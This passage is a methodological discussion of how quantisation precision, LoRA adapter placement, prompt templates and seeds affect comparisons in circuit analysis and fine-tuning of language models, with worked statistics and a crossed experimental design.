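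The choice of tasks also affected the comparison. With the terse commands, the 8-bit Llama could complete 19 tasks when no tool failed, and the 4-bit Llama only 10. When Hu scored each version on the tasks it could complete, the 4-bit model's recovery rate was 17.5 points higher. On the nine tasks both could complete, the rates were the same. When Hu scored all 20 tasks and counted those a version couldn't complete as failures, the 8-bit model's rate was 28.3 points higher. On the same measure, it was 15 points lower once Hu stopped accepting unevaluated expressions such as "200.0 * 0.5" as answers.

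Researchers studying circuits often make a similar selection by keeping only prompts that the model answers correctly. If they do this separately at each precision, the two circuits come from different prompts. Using only the prompts that every version answers correctly avoids this. But it may leave mostly easy prompts, so it helps to report how many each version lost.

### A one-seed advantage and a missing run

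In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, a book-length record of training runs, Verma (2026) describes an apparent precision effect that disappeared when the evaluation was repeated. The comparison was between two 32-billion-parameter models with LoRA adapters, one on an NF4 base and one on a bf16 base. On 30 competition mathematics questions, the bf16 version scored 6.7 percentage points higher, a difference of two questions. Over four evaluation seeds, the NF4 version averaged 52.5% and the bf16 version 50.0%, and Verma withdrew the claim of a bf16 advantage.

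The new difference isn't significant either. With standard deviations of 2.9 and 8.5 points across seeds, its standard error is about 4.5 points. On this test alone, a true difference of 10 points in either direction is still plausible, so the test doesn't establish Verma's conclusion that the two precisions perform equally well. On a larger test of 500 mathematics problems, the bf16 version scored 1.6 points higher. The seeds varied only the evaluation, so the standard deviations don't measure how much two training runs at the same precision would differ.

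The same record shows how a missing run limits a conclusion. On the 30 questions, Verma's 14-billion-parameter models changed as follows from their common base:

| Training | Precision | Steps | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | NF4 | 100 | +0.9 points |
| All weights | 8-bit | 200 | −10.8 points |
| All weights | bf16 | 200 | −23.6 points |

Verma concludes that LoRA preserves the model's reasoning while training all the weights destroys it, whatever the precision. This may well be right, especially as precision made little difference to LoRA in the larger model. But the first and last rows differ in precision and number of steps as well as in which weights were trained. A bf16 LoRA run with 200 steps would have isolated the effect of training all the weights.

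Labels also need checking. The directory name for the 32-billion-parameter model's NF4 run refers to NVFP4, a different 4-bit format. Verma had planned to use NVFP4, but on the available graphics cards the software would have converted the weights to bf16 when loading them.

### A crossed design

To separate the three choices, a researcher can run every combination of them:

- **Precision:** a 4-bit base and a 16-bit base.
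- **Trained group:** adapters on attention only, on the MLP blocks only, or on both.
- **Templates:** several sentence patterns, for example five.
- **Seeds:** several training runs per combination, for example three.

This requires $2 \times 3 \times 3 = 18$ trained models. Templates used only for analysis add no training runs, and five of them give 90 circuit analyses. Running the same templates on the two base models adds another ten analyses and shows which circuits existed before fine-tuning.

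All three groups use adapters because ordinary gradient steps can't update 4-bit codes. "Both" therefore means LoRA throughout the network, and a claim about training all the weights needs additional 16-bit runs. Each group's adapters should also have the same total number of trainable parameters, at least in a control.

Every cell of the design needs the same prompts, corruption, metric, replacement activations and cut-off, and the same 16-bit format for arithmetic. A null model at each precision shows whether the method itself behaves differently on rounded weights. The attention-sink study used a small design of this kind, crossing precision with corpus.

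Changing one choice at a time from a single starting point takes fewer runs, but assumes that the effects are additive. Han tested this by quantising parts of each model separately and together. At 3 bits, quantising the embedding table, attention weights and MLP weights of one Qwen model separately caused losses of 0.04, 1.34 and 1.86 points, a total of 3.24. When they were quantised together, the loss was 5.59 points. In another model, the joint loss was smaller than the sum. At 4 bits, with a separate scale for every 16 weights, the average discrepancy between the joint loss and the sum was never more than 0.17 points. Interactions may therefore be small in a good 4-bit build, but a researcher can't assume that in advance.

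### Two shifts that cancel

The following numbers are invented. A researcher patches one head on two templates at both precisions and measures its average effect on the logit difference:

| | Template A | Template B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| 4-bit | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.275 |
| Change | −0.30 | +0.25 | −0.025 |

From the averages alone, the head seems almost unaffected by quantisation. In fact, its effect falls by more than half on template A and more than triples on template B. At full precision it matters mainly for A, and at 4 bits mainly for B. The interaction measures this as a difference between differences:

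$$(0.50 - 0.10) - (0.20 - 0.35) = 0.55.$$

Han's data contain a real case of such cancellation. At 3 bits, a fine-tuned model retained 2.28 percentage points more of its full-precision score than its base model did on one set of documents and 2.08 points less on another, so the average difference was 0.1 points.

Whether an interaction of 0.55 is convincing depends on the number of seeds and how much the results vary between them. If each cell's result has a standard deviation of $\sigma$ across seeds, and the cells vary independently, the standard error of the interaction with $n$ seeds per cell is $2\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. With three seeds, the standard error is about 0.06 if $\sigma$ is 0.05, which makes the interaction clear, but about 0.58 if $\sigma$ is 0.5, in which case the whole pattern could be noise.

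A small interaction can also arise without any change in the head's role. If quantisation reduced every effect in the network by 20%, the head's effects would fall from 0.50 and 0.10 to 0.40 and 0.08, giving an interaction of 0.08. Reporting the full model's logit difference in each cell would reveal such a reduction. A uniform reduction can't explain the invented example, because the order of the two templates reverses there.

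### What each missing cell rules out

Few studies can afford all 18 models, and many claims don't need them. Leaving out part of the design limits what the study can claim:

| Left out | Claim the study can no longer support |
|---|---|
| All 16-bit cells | The finding holds in the original model. |
| All 4-bit cells | Quantisation does, or does not, change the finding. |
| The untrained base at the same precision | Fine-tuning created the effect. |
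| Adapters trained on the 16-bit base | What a QLoRA adapter learned is purely the task. |
| Adapters on both groups | The model learns the task in one group when it could use either. |
| Attention-only adapters | Changes to attention are enough to learn the task. |
| MLP-only adapters | Changes to the MLP blocks are enough to learn the task. |
| One combination of precision and trained group | Precision has the same effect whichever group is trained. |
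| All templates but one | The finding applies to the task in general. |
| All seeds but one | A difference between cells is larger than the variation between training runs. |

For example, a study of how an unmodified model handles one kind of sentence needs neither adapters nor 4-bit cells, as long as its conclusions cover only that kind of sentence.

### A cheaper order

With a small budget, a researcher can explore at 4 bits and use full precision only for the few claims that matter. The 4-bit model is good enough to screen hundreds of heads on several templates. The researcher then writes down a few predictions, each with a component, a direction and a minimum size, such as "patching this head lowers the logit difference by at least 0.2", and tests them at full precision on templates not used in the search. Only this last step needs enough memory for the 16-bit model, which might mean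 renting hardware for a few hours.

Confirming a claim about fine-tuning requires training a new adapter on the 16-bit base, because a reused QLoRA adapter would carry over any correction it had learned for quantisation error.

Screening in 4-bit first can discard components that matter only at full precision, just as several top heads dropped off the list in the attention-sink study. Keeping a longer list from the screening reduces this risk, but the researcher still can't claim to have found every important component.

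A failed prediction is ambiguous because both the precision and the templates have changed. Running the original templates at full precision helps to separate the two. If the effect is still missing, it probably depended on the 4-bit weights. If the effect appears, it probably depended on the original templates, and running the new templates at 4 bits would show whether precision also matters.
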